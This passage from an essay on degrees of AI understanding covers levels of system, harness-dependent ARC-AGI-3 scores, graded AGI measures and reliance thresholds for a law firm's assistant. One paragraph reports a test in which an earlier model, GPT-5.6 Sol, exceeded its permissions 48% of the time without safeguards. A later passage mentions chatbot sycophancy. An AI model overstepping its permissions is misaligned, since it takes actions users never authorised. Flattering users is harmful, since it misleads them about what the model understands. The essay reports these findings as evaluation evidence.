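Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of system, and the seller's claim could be about any of them:

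| Level | What it covers | The question about contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A type of system, such as language models in general | Do language models understand contracts? |
| Trained | One finished model, with its parameters fixed | Does the model in this assistant understand them? |
| Embedded | A trained model with tools, files or instructions it can use while working | Does it understand them when it can search the firm's files? |
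| Distributed | Models, tools and perhaps people, taken as one unit | Do the assistant and the lawyer who checks its work understand them together? |

At the embedded level, the model gets credit for understanding, though it has some help, while at the distributed level the whole unit gets the credit. The seller's two results are about different systems, because the model took the exam without the firm's files. A single product may also send each question to one of several models, so the firm may not know which model it is judging.

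It is just as unclear what the system is supposed to understand. Understanding a lease could mean finding the clause that lets the landlord end it, working out whether he can still use that clause after accepting late rent for a year, or knowing what the two parties were trying to achieve.

A firm that wants work done can usually judge a model's understanding by what the model can do. Someone studying how the model works might instead look for internal states that represent who owes what to whom under a lease. Few people would say that understanding a lease requires any particular conscious experience.

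A high bar exam score is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a law graduate. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 could score in the top 10%. A graduate with that score can probably apply the law to new cases, but a language model may not be able to, just as GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but failed to use it. Chen and colleagues also cite the New York lawyers whom a judge sanctioned in 2023 for filing a brief with fake cases from ChatGPT.

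After the fourth step, the firm might conclude that, with access to its files, this version of the assistant can find the termination clause in ordinary commercial leases about 96% of the time. Nobody has tested whether the assistant can tell what happens when two clauses conflict. The firm's claim is less impressive than the seller's, but the firm can check it and knows what it would be relying on.

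Developers make similar claims about real systems. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as having "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", and says users can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. One OpenAI test gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about overstepping, but it doesn't establish how well Astra understands user intent, because a model could stay within its permissions and still misread what the user wanted, or understand the user perfectly and overstep anyway.

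### One model with two scores

The choice of system can change a result a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

The difference lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations, so Astra can build on its previous work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score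 in the Standard harness.

Both scores are for embedded systems, since even the Standard harness lets the model keep notes. Neither shows what the trained model understands without help.

Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other companies' models, because all the models were tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this harness, far below Astra. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW admits it did too.

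But we can't infer from 62.7% that Astra failed to understand about a third of the games. It may have worked out a rule but not written it down, and like someone with severe amnesia, it has to rely on its own notes. Still, remembering what you have learned is part of understanding a long game, so the lower score isn't just a result of the setup. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

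The 99.9% result shows that Astra, with OpenAI's features, can find out how unfamiliar games work and win them. At its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. If understanding is an ability, this is strong evidence that the combined system understands these games. But we can't infer from it whether the system would understand a lease, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

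If understanding depends on an internal model, both scores are only indirect evidence, and Astra's notes are more informative. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position and direction, and that it is carrying nothing. ARC Prize found many such notes, in a shorthand Astra made up for each game. However, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can learn less about how Astra plays from the setup in which it plays best.

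OpenAI had already argued for its own setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also favour testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. They admit that this is odd, like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. That matters if we want to know what a network has learned, but a law firm will use the network with its tools.

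### Do graded measures grade understanding?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a single score from 0 to 100%. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The score covers ten equally weighted abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

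GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't measure how much of a person's understanding it had. Some of the ten abilities, such as reaction speed, have little to do with understanding. The others are more closely related to it, but evaluators test them by setting tasks, which measures performance. Hendrycks and colleagues do try to examine how a system achieves its performance. They warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a system that can't form lasting memories might reread a huge amount of text instead. OpenAI's features for Astra look like a workaround of this kind, although Burnell and colleagues would count them as part of the system.

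The critique *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. Under the five-step guide, this leaves both the system and the required ability partly unspecified.

The total also depends on how we combine the scores. GPT-5 got 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10, which add up to 57 out of 100, or 57%. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead, the total would be zero, because one score is zero. Raising that score to 1 would raise the sum only to 58%, but it would raise the other total to about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be seriously impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

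Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose profiling AI systems on ten faculties, but they don't claim that the profile measures understanding. They look at what a system can accomplish and deliberately ignore how it does so. For each faculty, they would calculate what percentage of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education the system outperforms. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but outperforming most of these adults doesn't show that a system can do specialist work such as contract law. A look-up table containing the right answers would get full marks, so Burnell and colleagues want test questions that the system has never seen.

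### When is it good enough to rely on?

A graded measure doesn't remove the need for decisions. The firm either lets the assistant review a contract unsupervised or it doesn't.

People often set such thresholds by convention. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system is "competent" on this scale if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people, and "expert" if it matches the 90th. Nothing special happens at either point, but the labels are useful as long as everyone uses them the same way.

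The threshold for relying on an AI assistant should depend on the stakes. Suppose that using the assistant to read a clause, instead of paying a lawyer, gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, relying on it pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). For a clause about parking spaces, the gain might be $50 and the loss $150, so the assistant would need to be right more than 75% of the time. For a clause in a company merger, the gain might be $500 and the loss $99,500, which raises the threshold to 99.5%. An assistant that was right 96% of the time would be good enough for the parking clause but not for the merger clause, although its understanding would be the same in both cases.

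Even if reliability is what matters, the firm still has reason to care about understanding, because it only knows how reliable the assistant was on the contracts it tested. Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture of general methods and shallow shortcuts in language models has significant implications for how far we can trust them. An assistant that finds termination clauses by their usual position on the page may do well on ordinary leases but fail on an unusual one. Evidence about how it finds them helps the firm judge how it will perform outside the test. The firm still needs to try the assistant on its real work, a step Burnell and colleagues call "absolutely critical".

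The same applies in medicine. Chen and colleagues contrast a therapy chatbot with an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs, and expect the second to be more controversial. A hospital could reduce the risk by having a doctor approve every prescription. The hospital would then rely on a distributed system and should test the doctor and the machine together, because a doctor who has approved 200 good prescriptions in a row may not read the next one carefully.

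### Can it answer for what it says?

When we hold someone answerable for a statement, we do more than rely on it. We expect her to give her reasons, recognise a good objection, withdraw the statement if it was wrong, and sometimes make up for the harm it caused. She needs to understand what she said to do most of this, and she can understand it better or worse.

A chatbot may be able to explain its reading of a clause and correct it when a lawyer points out a mistake, which is a good reason to ask it for explanations. But a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation can't keep a promise it made then, and one that owns nothing can't pay compensation. It is also unclear what we would be holding to account, since the model, the running copy and the conversation can be separated from one another.

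More understanding would not fix these problems. A seventeen-year-old may understand a loan agreement better than her parents do, yet courts in many countries will usually refuse to hold her to it. The law sets a minimum age instead of testing each borrower's understanding, partly because a clear line takes less work to apply and is harder to dispute. It could also draw a clear line for machines, regardless of how much they understand.

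Even if understanding has degrees, someone still has to answer for an AI system's mistakes. A firm that sends a client bad advice can be responsible whether the advice came from an AI assistant, a junior lawyer or a misprinted textbook. Making the assistant answerable too early risks letting the people who built it and chose to use it blame something that loses nothing by being blamed.

### Could it be harmed?

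A being has moral standing if we owe it some consideration for its own sake. On a common view, this requires that it can feel pain, pleasure or something else that is good or bad for it. On that view, moral standing doesn't depend on how well a being understands contracts. A newborn baby, for example, understands nothing about them but can be harmed.

In Kim's terms, a system might score highly on how well its internal states reflect the world and how much its reports depend on those states, even if we don't know whether it experiences anything. He says this third value is "not zero but currently indeterminate" for artificial systems. Averaging it with the other two would be a mistake, because an unknown value isn't necessarily low and the other scores give no reason to raise it.

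Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness also can't infer from such scores that the system is conscious, since on that view the scores don't show that it understands. Others hold that frustrating a being's desires can harm it even if it isn't conscious. Tests of behaviour might then be relevant, but they would need to detect lasting desires of the system's own, and skill with leases isn't evidence of those.

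The stakes also affect this threshold differently. When a firm relies on an assistant, overestimating it is the worse mistake, so higher stakes call for stronger evidence. When the question is moral standing, the worse mistake may be to underestimate the system. If the possible suffering is great, even a small chance that the system can suffer could justify a precaution that is easy to take. A more burdensome precaution would need a higher chance. In both cases, the threshold applies to the probability that the system can suffer, which nobody should infer from a score for understanding.

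### What can go wrong with talk of degrees?

A follower of Searle could object that treating understanding as a matter of degree makes a difference in kind look like a difference in amount. If a machine scores 70% on a test and a lawyer scores 90%, the machine may lack something that a higher score would not provide, even though it seems to have most of what the lawyer has.

This objection is serious against single scores but much weaker against a profile, because a profile can include a row for whatever the critic thinks is missing and mark it with a zero or a question mark. We can also make one row a requirement, so that skill elsewhere can't make up for a zero in it. A profile can't settle whether Searle is right to require a kind of meaning that programs can't produce, but he can use it to show where he disagrees. The risk is that people will leave out the rows they can't measure and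 then forget about them.

Another worry is that people will give machines too much credit. Someone who hears that an assistant "partly understands" contracts may imagine a trainee lawyer, who knows when a task is beyond her and asks for help. The assistant may do neither. Chen and colleagues warn that we can misplace our trust when we assume a good result shows the same thing about a machine as it would about a person. They also mention sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users, which can make a system seem to understand someone when it is only telling him what he wants to hear.

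Making a claim more specific helps only if people keep the details when they repeat it. Almost as soon as people began repeating Astra's 99.9%, they stopped mentioning the harness, and "finds termination clauses in ordinary leases" could easily be shortened to "understands contracts". The plain verdicts are hardly safer, though, because "it understands" encourages even more trust, and "it understands nothing" may lead people to underestimate what a system can do, including the damage it can cause. People are more likely to repeat a warning if it is part of the claim, as in "It can find the clause, but don't ask it whether the clause still applies."

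The hardest objection is that "it has some understanding" may be impossible to refute. Whatever the system gets wrong, a defender can say that it understands in some other respect or to a lower degree. The fourth step of the guide can make this worse. Suppose the assistant fails on employment contracts, so the seller narrows the claim to leases. When it fails on unusual leases, he narrows the claim to ordinary ones, and eventually to leases like those in the test, which a look-up table could handle too.

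Narrowing a claim is legitimate if the new claim faces a new test it could fail. The seller should say in advance which leases the assistant can handle and how many mistakes would prove him wrong. Claims about degrees of understanding can be tested this way. For example, before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even AI systems that solved unfamiliar games would still need more actions than people. Astra's results in the adapter showed this was wrong.
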